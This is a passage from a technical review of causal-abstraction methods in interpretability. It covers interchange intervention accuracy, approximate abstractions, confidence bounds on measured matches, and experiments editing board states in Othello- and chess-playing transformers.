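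They also measured the effect in real models for three common kinds of edit, including the DAS variant that Wu and colleagues had applied to Alpaca. In each case, the edited hidden states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from each other.

The deviation does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that sends the deviation to zero, the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the deviation. The deviation can still mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside that layer, so the harm depends on the claim. It is more serious when the edit activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind.

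Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer of three units that stay at zero unless their input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the units' total is above zero and as B otherwise. The third unit stays at zero for every natural input. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the two classes' hidden states to each of the two class-B states, which is a standard way to turn one class into another. The network now classifies both as A, so the change looks equally successful in the output. But the first unit produces the change in one case, as it can for a natural member of A, while in the other the change comes entirely from the third unit.

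An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the decision also depends on a separate context value. The same edit gives class A when this value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the edit, the context does not produce class C at any value below 1. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this side effect, and testing every context is rarely possible.

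Grant and colleagues keep edited hidden states closer to natural ones by adding a penalty when they train the alignment. They average natural hidden states from inputs in which the variables already have the values the edit should produce, and penalize the edited state for its distance from this average. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, they replaced the usual training objective with a version of the penalty that covers only the aligned directions. This cut the mismatch between edited and natural states along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Alignments trained this way also transferred better to unseen classes, and runs with a larger mismatch tended to transfer worse. Grant and colleagues do not claim to have removed hidden pathways.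 A small deviation can still activate one, and they have no general method for identifying the harmful deviations.

A simulator makes this kind of check easy because it can generate a sequence in which a body reaches position 3 with velocity 1, and the network can run on that sequence without any edit. The last row of the table shows such a run. Swapping h₃ gives 2, 0, 1, which differs from that run only in an activation that no later layer uses. The halfway swap gives 1.5, −0.5, 2, which differs in the two activations that the next layer uses. Comparing the activations therefore reveals the illusion even though all three predictions are 4. In a real network, the natural states will also vary with the rest of the input, so researchers would need many such runs to see which differences matter.

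### False failures and planted mechanisms

A failed test may only mean that the search missed the right alignment. Sutter and colleagues tested a third algorithm for the two matching pairs, which copies the first of the four objects into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, including the non-linear one, but further experiments suggested that the network's hidden states do contain the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to a map that was too small.

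The choice of activations can also cause a failure, as in an example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. A network computes whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. Now align h₁ with the first input and h₂ with the second. Take h₁ from a run on (1, 0), where it is 0.45, and h₂ from a run on (0, 1), where it is 0.5. Both copied values stand for "true", but their sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

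The fault is in the alignment, since each unit contains a little of the other input. The failed swap above put the network in a state that no input produces. A general linear map can undo the mixture and recover x₁ and x₂ exactly. Every swap in those coordinates produces the hidden state of an ordinary input, so all 32 succeed.

Geiger and colleagues' method, interchange intervention training, changes the network instead of the map. The researcher decides in advance which activations should carry which variable. Training then compares swaps in the network with the matching swaps in the causal model, as DAS does, but adjusts the network's weights instead of a rotation. If the error over all swaps reaches zero, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. The converse doesn't hold, since the small network passes all 32 swaps after a single training step on the failed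 swap, although its error is still above zero.

Interchange intervention training was originally meant to build known structure into networks, and Geiger and colleagues report that it improved generalization on tasks with images, commands and pairs of sentences. But a network with a planted mechanism can also be used to check the methods that look for mechanisms. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, and InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained with a form of interchange intervention training to carry out known algorithms. If a method misses the planted variable, the result is a false failure. Untrained networks provide the opposite check. They have learned no mechanism, so a high score on them is a false pass. The most flexible maps failed this check on the sentences about giving, where they could not distinguish an untrained network from one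 that had learned the task.

Error rates measured on planted mechanisms are probably lower than they would be on learned ones. A compiler can keep each variable in its own set of directions, but nothing in ordinary training encourages this. Interchange intervention training also makes networks easier to test, because it trains them to pass the kind of swaps the test uses, which create mixed hidden states that no input produces. A network trained only to predict the next observation has not been trained on such states, so it may respond badly to a swap even if the alignment is right. It may also keep several copies of a variable, so that changing one has little effect. A method that misses planted variables is therefore unlikely to do well on learned ones, but success on planted variables is weaker evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

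### The known counterfactual and the unknown alignment

The simulator completely removes one source of error because it gives the correct result of an edit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on language models usually lacks this. If changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that this edit causes refusals under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that researchers have found the model's mechanism for refusing. They think that without controlled supervision, researchers largely can't verify claims about what would have happened in a particular case under an intervention nobody observed. A simulator can provide this supervision because it can repeat a run with the same random choices and only one velocity changed.

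In the network with three activations, predictions after swaps cannot distinguish "h₃ carries the velocity" from "the halfway direction carries the velocity", so the alignment remains open. If these predictions are the only evidence, the two hypotheses belong to the same equivalence class, which is Joshi and colleagues' term for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Comparing the hidden states after swaps with those of ordinary runs separates the two.

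Researchers can also use a simulator to separate variables that always occur together. Suppose that heavier discs are always larger in the training data, and that the simulator's collisions depend only on mass. An alignment that labels a group of activations "size" could pass every swap, although "mass" would be the correct label. Researchers could generate small, heavy discs to see which label predicts the network's behavior. If neither label fits, the reason may be that the network handles unfamiliar discs badly.

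## Partial and approximate matches

Few trained networks match a simulator for every edit. Researchers more often get a score like 78%, or predictions that are close to the simulator's but not equal to them. Beckers and Halpern named approximate abstraction as the next step for their theory, arguing that mappings between levels are only roughly correct in most real settings.

### Four ways to fall short

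A match that covers only some variables or only some inputs is a partial abstraction. Swapping position might work in every run, for example, while no edit to the hidden state changes velocity correctly. Or the network might follow the simulator while two discs move freely but not when they collide. A network may also match a coarser simulator, with fewer or less detailed variables. Or it may match the full simulator with a bounded error, so that its discs are never more than 0.1 from the simulator's.

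A small error on every input may be harmless, but a network that matches the simulator on only some inputs can be wrong by any amount on the others. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from one overall score. For example, if they test four variables equally often, they get an IIA of 75% whether one variable always fails and the other three never do, or all four fail in a quarter of the swaps.

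### Average and worst-case error

The basic definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the worst case. Let b be an input and d a distance between simulator states. In the notation used for the commuting condition, the simulator is an approximate abstraction of the network with error α if

d( τ(N[I](b)), S[ω(I)](b) ) ≤ α  for every edit I and every input b.

When α = 0, this reduces to the exact condition. The researcher's choice of distance determines which mistakes count. For example, a researcher who cares only about the discs' positions could give velocity errors a weight of zero.

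If the inputs have probabilities, one can average the error over inputs instead of taking the worst input, while still taking the worst edit. Another version limits the probability of an error of at least β, which is useful when small errors are tolerable but large ones are not. The choice matters because an average can hide rare, large errors. Suppose one network is off by 0.1 in each of 100 runs, while another is exact in 99 runs and off by 10 in the last. Both have an average error of 0.1, but their worst errors are 0.1 and 10. A network that has learned free motion but not collisions would probably show the second pattern if collisions are rare in the data.

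The worst case can also be too strict. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of setting a room to 70°F. One could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people who talk about room temperature don't mean that. They therefore average the error over the detailed ways of carrying out each high-level edit, weighted by how likely each way is, and then take the largest average across high-level edits. In a network, many patterns of activations may stand for velocity −1, including some that no input produces. Weighting them by how often they occur in ordinary runs would discount failures on patterns that rarely or never occur.

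IIA is more lenient than any of these definitions because it also averages over edits. If a velocity occurs in 1% of the sources, IIA drops by only one percentage point when every swap that uses that velocity fails.

### The center of mass of two bodies

A coarser simulator can be an exact description of the original one. Take two bodies on a line with masses m₁ and m₂, positions x₁ and x₂, and velocities v₁ and v₂. Their center of mass c and its velocity w are

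c = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂)/(m₁ + m₂),  w = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂)/(m₁ + m₂).

A collision changes m₁v₁ and m₂v₂ by opposite amounts, so the center of mass's velocity, w, stays the same. If no outside force acts, the center of mass, c, moves like a single free body, with cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + wₜ and wₜ₊₁ = wₜ, even when the two bodies collide.

The light body has mass 1, starts at position 0 and moves at velocity 2. The heavy body has mass 3, starts at position 8 and moves at velocity −2. They meet at position 4 at step 2. The table shows the next two steps under three collision rules.

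| At the collision, the bodies | Light body, steps 3 and 4 | Heavy body, steps 3 and 4 | Center of mass, steps 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounce without losing energy | 0, −4 | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| stick together | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| pass through each other | 6, 8 | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose the simulator makes the bodies bounce, but the network has learned to let them pass through each other. If we swap in both velocities from another run, the network's center of mass moves exactly as the coarse model predicts. But the positions of the individual bodies are wrong as soon as they meet, and at step 4 they are off by 12 and 4.

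The coarse model treats the two velocities as one variable, so different edits to the bodies can count as the same edit. Changing the velocities to either 3 and −1 or 6 and −2 sets w to 0 and stops the center of mass. This makes "set w to 0" a well-defined intervention, unlike "raise total cholesterol". The unweighted midpoint of the two bodies would not work, because its velocity changes from 0 to −2 at the bounce, and the new velocity depends on details that the midpoint leaves out.

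A bound on the detailed model's error also limits the coarse model's error, but not the reverse. The error in the center of mass is a weighted average of the two bodies' errors, so if each body is within 0.1 of its correct position, the center of mass is too. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows that, in general, an error in the detailed model can grow or shrink by some factor in the coarse one, because the distances used to measure error in the two models need not be related. We can therefore infer little about the individual bodies from a small coarse error, but it does show that one can control where the pair goes as a whole.

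### Several models for different inputs

A network may also use different procedures for different inputs, or finish a calculation earlier for some inputs than for others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they trained further until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They considered seven high-level models, each with one inner variable, which was one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. They used DAS to look for each variable in every layer.

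In layers 1 to 4, the separate numbers had high IIA, so the network had apparently not added anything yet. By layer 11, only the full sum still matched. In between, the scores changed gradually, and every model except the full sum matched only in part. The full sum scored perfectly in all layers, but this model is trivial because its inner variable is the answer itself, so its score doesn't show how the network computes that answer.

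Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine models by assigning each input to one of them. In their illustration, a network summing three numbers starts by adding the first two if the first number is at most 3, starts with the last two if it is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if it is larger. They measure faithfulness by IIA, and the strength of the hypothesis, or its coverage, by the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but no coverage. Faithfulness is usually lower when one non-trivial model covers every input.

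To find a good assignment of inputs to models, the method tests swaps in both directions between every two inputs and gives the pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. For each model, it ranks the inputs by how well they score with the others and adds them to a set in that order as long as the average pair score stays above a chosen threshold. The largest set goes to its model, and the procedure repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

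In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than their component models did at thresholds of 90% and above. The gain was clearest on a second task with 64 logical expressions. In layer 10, single models covered at most about half of the expressions with perfect faithfulness, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each model alone already covered everything, so combining them had no benefit.

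The procedure scores only swaps between inputs assigned to the same model. If two models cover 50% and 25% of the inputs, coverage is 75%, but swaps within the two sets make up only 0.5² + 0.25², or about 31%, of all swaps. The procedure also chooses the sets using the same swaps it scores, so some of the coverage may be due to chance.

### Sorting inputs into well and badly explained regions

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a similar division mainly to find out what is wrong with a hypothesis. Their method has four steps:

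1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for instance with DAS.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. These groups are the well-explained buckets, and the remaining inputs form the other bucket.
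4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally hard in general, so the third step uses an approximate search that starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs.

Li and colleagues first tested a logic task in which the label is "(A and B) or C", with A, B and C each a claim that two of six symbols are equal or different. GPT-2 small learned the task with 99.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a place in layer 7 where swapping the answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true.

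This pattern suggests that the aligned activations carry C rather than the answer. If "A and B" is false in both base and source, the answer is just C, so swapping C has the same effect as swapping the answer. If "A and B" is true in both, the answer is true whatever C is, so the swap changes nothing. If it is true in only one, swapping C gives the wrong result whenever C is false in the source. If A, B and C are each true half the time, activations that carry exactly C should score 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or about 81%, which is close to the measured value. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure on it, and recovered A and B separately. They conclude that the network follows the intended formula rather than the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

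The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and ends with a question about who filled a certain container. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then looks up the name there. On 512 prompts, only 24% of the pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and badly for the six in between. Earlier work had found the same pattern by inspecting each position. A classifier that sorted new prompts by this position selected a region with an IIA of 90%. Another, using features extracted from the model's activations, reached 98%.

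The third task used Llama-3.1-8B and covered the languages people speak in different cities. The researchers trained an alignment to change a city's language without changing its other attributes, such as its continent. The alignment's IIA on held-out cases was only 14.3%, but the graph had two dense buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

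### When a division explains a network

In the logic task, the division into buckets led to a better hypothesis. The boundary between the buckets corresponded to a variable missing from the high-level model. After adding it, the researchers could look for it in the network and test it with swaps. A simulator has many candidates for such a boundary. For example, if velocity swaps work except when the discs touch, the boundary matches a branch in the simulator's update rule, and the next step is to test how the network handles contact.

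In the English bucket, by contrast, nearly every base has the same language as its source, so the correct result of a swap is no change, and an edit that did nothing would score just as well. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the alignment has collapsed the language attribute into a few clusters. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the swap can change the language, and the 14.3% is more informative. The same problem would arise if someone sorted moving bodies by velocity and then tested velocity swaps within each group.

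A useful check is to report how much the swapped variable varies within each bucket, along with the score of an edit that does nothing. A hypothesis should also predict what happens when values are swapped between buckets. The explanation in the logic task predicts which of these swaps should fail, whereas a hypothesis that excludes them is easier to satisfy.

If a network switches between procedures, something inside it must do the switching. The classifiers do not test this, since one that predicts the bucket from the network's activations is a probe, which can show that the activations contain this information but not that the network uses it to switch. Testing this requires changing the supposed switch and checking whether the network starts to follow the other procedure.

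Restricting the test to inputs the network answers correctly also limits the claim. The restriction suits a study of how the network gets its right answers. But wrong answers are evidence against the claim that the network computes what its simulator computes, so a researcher testing that claim should report how many inputs were removed.

### Confidence bounds on a measured match

Since researchers usually test a sample of swaps, part of any difference between two scores may be chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score like IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of edits. If each trial gets a score between 0 and 1 and the number of independent trials n is fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is within

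√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true average. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points. To get within one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This bound is not valid if the experimenter checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among the sample sizes, giving size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). After 1,000 swaps, the margin is 9.5 points instead of 4.3.

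For each possible value of the true average, a second version tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler whose bets would be fair if that value were right. At 95% confidence, it rules out a value once the gambler's capital has grown twentyfold, which is unlikely if the bets are fair. This version takes far fewer trials when the scores vary little.

Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, using smaller networks as the high-level models instead of a readable algorithm. Each smaller network keeps only some of the 512 units in one of the original's layers. Each trial replaced the activations of a random selection of the kept units with their activations on another image. When the smaller network kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, and each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated match was 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 trials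 to establish that the true value was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. With a 50% chance of swapping each unit, the match fell to 68.9%, and none of the smaller networks reached 90%. A bound on a match is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of edits.

Researchers may want to focus on edits that seem likely to fail. Asiaee's method allows this by weighting each trial by the edit's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used. The weighted average still refers to the stated distribution. In the direct comparison, however, plain random sampling required the lowest median number of trials, both to confirm a high score and to rule one out.

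Reporting the best of several results also calls for a correction. Someone who tests 12 layers and reports the best can divide δ by 12, which widens the fixed-sample margin for 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 5.6 points. This correction is hardly practical for buckets, because the search chooses from an enormous number of possible sets of inputs. It is easier to let the classifier sort new inputs and measure the score on those. The 512 prompts in the Gemma experiment form 130,816 pairs, but one can't use that number as n because pairs that share a prompt are not independent.

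All these bounds concern averages. If 1,000 independent swaps all succeed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of swaps fail, but this does not limit how large the failures are. Asiaee also notes that the method does not establish whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure. In the network with three activations, the halfway direction that works through an unused route would get the same bound as the activation that normally carries the velocity.

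## Board-game transformers: decoding the board and changing it

The best-known tests of a network against its simulator use board games. A program that implements the rules can compute the exact position and the legal next moves after any list of moves. A network trained on such lists, which contain only the names of squares, is never given the board, so it has to infer whatever information it needs about the position from the moves.

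*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for testing whether language models track state, because researchers always know the exact state of the game. It tested networks through their outputs, using prompts whose correct continuation depends on the position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of a network trained on Othello and tried to change the board it had inferred. According to the essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the first two Othello studies are perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models form internal models of a world.

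### Reading a board from a list of moves

Li and colleagues chose Othello because it is simpler than chess but still has far too many possible games for a network to memorize. The 8 × 8 board starts with four discs in the center, and a move is legal only if it encloses at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the same color.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. One copy was trained on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction of the copy trained on random games was illegal in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Othello has four possible opening moves, and to test for memorization, a third copy was trained with every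 game that began with a particular one of them left out, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Whether a square is occupied follows directly from the list of moves, but the color of a disc depends on every later move that could have flipped it. Linear probes for black, white and empty misclassified at least 20% of the squares in every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they misclassified in an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer of the trained network but about 26% in the untrained one, so they could not simply compute the board from traces of the moves.

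### Changing one disc

To change a disc, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden state x by gradient descent,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board and α is the step size. They edited the hidden state at the latest move, starting in layer 4 and repeating the edit in every later layer. The repetition is necessary because later layers bring in information from earlier moves, which the edit has not touched. In one example, the flipped disc had its original color again one layer after the first edit, and it stayed flipped only after further edits.

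The simulator then lists the N legal moves on the edited board, and the network's N most probable moves should match them. The score counts the illegal moves among the N predictions plus the legal moves that are missing, so each wrong move counts twice. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions before the edit. Because an edit with any wrong move scores at least 2, at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

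In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors after the edit, compared with 2.59 before it. This is stronger evidence than success on ordinary boards, because the network can't have learned the legal moves for these positions from its training games.

This method finds the edit with a gradient based only on the probe's reading, whereas distributed alignment search uses the simulator's edited output. The legal moves are therefore a largely independent test, although Li and colleagues did report the starting layer that worked best. The score depends only on which moves rank highest, so it would miss an edit that left the legal moves with very unequal probabilities.

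Li and colleagues also changed each disc on a board in turn and recorded the effect on the probability of one move. In the network trained on random games, the discs with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones.

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

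The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The product m = c·p is then 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty. On the same network, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75% for probes using the black, white and empty labels.

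Suppose the hidden state stores m along one direction and p along another. The color is their product, which no weighted sum of m and p can equal. A linear probe therefore can't recover the color, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

A move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs between the player's own. Using m is simpler for the network because this one rule covers both players, while a rule about black and white would need two versions. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier positions in the sequence, that attend only to one player's moves. This supports the new description without relying on probes.

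Simulators that label discs "black" and "white" print exactly the same games as simulators that label them "mine" and "theirs". For the body on a line, a linear map could translate between two equivalent descriptions. Here the translation multiplies a disc's colour by whose turn it is, so the choice of description decides whether a linear test succeeds. Someone who had tried only black and white would have concluded that the network has no linear representation of the board. The choice also affects which variables count as persistent. A black disc stays black until the opponent encloses it, but it changes between "mine" and "theirs" after every move.

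Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Their example is a network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two bodies. One can call this unit a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

The edit is much simpler when the probe labels discs "mine" or "yours". Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's direction for one of these labels to the hidden state in every layer, without gradient descent, and the model then made 0.10 errors on average. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, which no move in Othello can do, and led to 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

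The board doesn't account for all of the network's predictions, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer where they could read the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and more often so toward the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Edits in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. They suspect that the network has several ways of finding legal moves. If so, a successful edit shows that the board can determine the prediction, but in ordinary runs the network may often reach it another way.

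### Boards that can be read but not changed

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the hidden state in one layer at a time. They took an unfinished game with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the network on the game followed by B. In the chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state with one that the probe decoded as the board after A. They then compared the output with that of an unedited run on the game followed by A, averaging over 50 games.

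The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes read 99.5% of the squares correctly there. This can happen because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running hidden state, so the board can remain readable after the last layer that uses it. Editing the board after that layer doesn't change the predicted moves.

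Shallow networks gave a similar result. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. But editing this board did not change the predictions as the rules require, although it did in a network with four layers and one head. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks represent the board without using it. This may also be another case where the edits came too late, because only the output layer follows the hidden state of a one-layer network. That layer takes weighted sums, and whether a move is legal isn't a weighted sum of the contents of the squares.

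Hazineh and colleagues suggest that late in the game the network may rely on surface statistics instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues' late-game edits worked when applied to every layer, which counts against this as a full explanation. The rules of the game also matter, along with depth and timing. Brodjian and colleagues later found that simpler versions of the rules make the board harder to edit, although it remains easy to read.

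### Chess and the skill of the players

Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had seen too few games. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the text of 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. More than 99% of their moves were legal. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Following the Othello work, Karvonen trained separate probes for white's moves and black's moves.

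To remove a piece that the network was about to move, he subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the edit raised the larger network's share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%.

This test is easier than the one for Othello. Most of the illegal moves without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged those moves would score well. The network also doesn't have to find every legal move. But the edit does seem to clear the square. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. Karvonen's example is a queen moving to the square where a pawn had stood. As a side effect, deleting one pawn made the positions of other pawns less distinct in the probes'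 output.

The effect again depended on the layer. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the smaller network, 85.5% of the moves were legal after an edit in layer 5. After an edit in layer 8, the last layer, only 42.5% were legal, barely more than the 41.0% without any edit.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board a probe reads from a chess network and the network's predictions. On move sequences designed to provoke illegal predictions, the probe's board was closer to the truth than the predictions were. Training the network together with a board probe barely improved how reliably it followed the rules. The probe reads the final layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect, so these results are compatible with Karvonen's. But they show that training a network to keep a readable board in its final layer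 doesn't make it use that board.

Human games also depend on the players' skill, which isn't in the rules. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. He then took the average hidden state over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added a multiple of the difference to the network's hidden state during play.

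In ordinary games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, adding the difference raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate much more, from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by weak players, so the unedited network was probably imitating weak play.

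The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal after someone removes a pawn, but not how a particular game would have continued if the players had been 400 rating points stronger, because no program generated the human games. The skill edit changes play in the expected direction, but nobody can check the size of that change against a known counterfactual.

### One network trained on several sets of rules

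In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games, drawn from standard Othello and three variants, to find out whether a network keeps a separate board for each game. The table compares the directions that linear probes found for the same square and content in standard Othello and in each variant. A similarity of 1 means that the two directions are identical.

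| Variant | Difference from standard Othello | Similarity | Similarity after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | different starting position, moves must touch one's own disc, enclosed discs disappear | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | same rules, but scrambled names for the squares | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

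Even random directions reach a similarity of about 0.68 after the best rotation, so the last column is meaningful only well above that value.

To measure how well the networks predicted, Chawla and colleagues used

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's prediction, U gives every move the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and uniform guessing scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98, including those trained on two games.

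Chawla and colleagues then edited the board in one game with the directions found for the other, again flipping or erasing discs. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the game's own directions. This is almost inevitable for NoMidFlip, because the directions are nearly the same. The result for DelFlank is more informative, because its directions and rules both differ considerably. They caution that they edited all eight layers at once, which may push the hidden state further than necessary, and they trained each network only once.

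In the experiment with scrambled names, Chawla and colleagues changed the whole hidden state. They estimated one rotation from pairs of ordinary and renamed games. They then gave the network an ordinary game, rotated its hidden state in one layer and let the later layers continue. The network predicted the renamed moves almost perfectly, compared with an α of −2.9 without the rotation. This worked in every layer except the last, where the results got worse as the game went on. The later layers evidently process both versions of the game in the same way, which edits to single discs cannot show.

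A mixture of games also changes the simulator's state, which must now include the game being played. The same list of moves may be legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, so a predictor that doesn't know the game may need both boards. The best prediction then weights each game by its probability given the moves so far. If both games are equally likely, and one allows moves a and b while the other allows b, c, d and e, then a should get a probability of 1/4, b 3/8, and c, d and e 1/8 each.

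Chawla and colleagues located the information about which game is being played in a few components of layers 4 and 5. They edited these components while the game was still ambiguous, and considered only moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Standard Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48 without an edit. Editing toward NoMidFlip lowered this share to 0.01, an almost complete switch. Editing toward standard Othello raised it only to 0.68, where a complete switch would give 1.

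If a simulator tracks only one board, changing the game should also change that board. A simpler edit along a single direction in layer 5 made the network favor NoMidFlip moves but hardly changed the NoMidFlip board that the probes read. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network keeps both boards and uses the game variable to select between them. With DelFlank, long ambiguous games are so rare in training that the network commits to standard Othello early, and probes read only about 67% of the DelFlank board correctly in layer 5. Editing the game variable in layer 2 shifted the predictions toward DelFlank and raised this accuracy to 77.4%. This edit tests how the game variable affects the internal board as well as the final output, though the match with the simulator is clearly partial.

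### Which parts of the simulator the edits reach

Changing a single square in the Othello network's internal board changes its next-move predictions much as the same change would in the simulator. The evidence for other variables is less complete. In chess, for example, the state includes facts that aren't visible on the board, such as whether a player may still castle, but Karvonen's board probes cover only the 64 squares.

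The board edits also leave the update rule largely untested, because they are scored only on the next move. Suppose we change a white disc to black and black then plays elsewhere. In the simulator the disc stays black, but at the next step the network may work out its color again from the list of moves, which still implies a white disc. Testing this would require continuing the game after the edit and comparing the network with the simulator over several moves.

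One experiment by Nanda and colleagues comes closer to testing the update rule. They found a direction that marks discs flipped by the latest move, and subtracted it for one of those discs. The network's predictions then largely matched a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. The network therefore uses a result of the latest update, but this doesn't show that it computes the board by applying one update after another, and Nanda and colleagues point out that eight layers are too few for that. It must combine the moves in some other way, perhaps through many local rules about particular moves and squares, as some researchers have argued.

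## Othello and moving discs under one protocol

The Othello and chess studies used different networks, editing methods and scores, so comparing them can't show why an edit works in one network and fails in another. Brodjian and colleagues removed most of these differences. For each of several simulators, they trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on 18 million sequences. They then tried the same three editing methods on every network.

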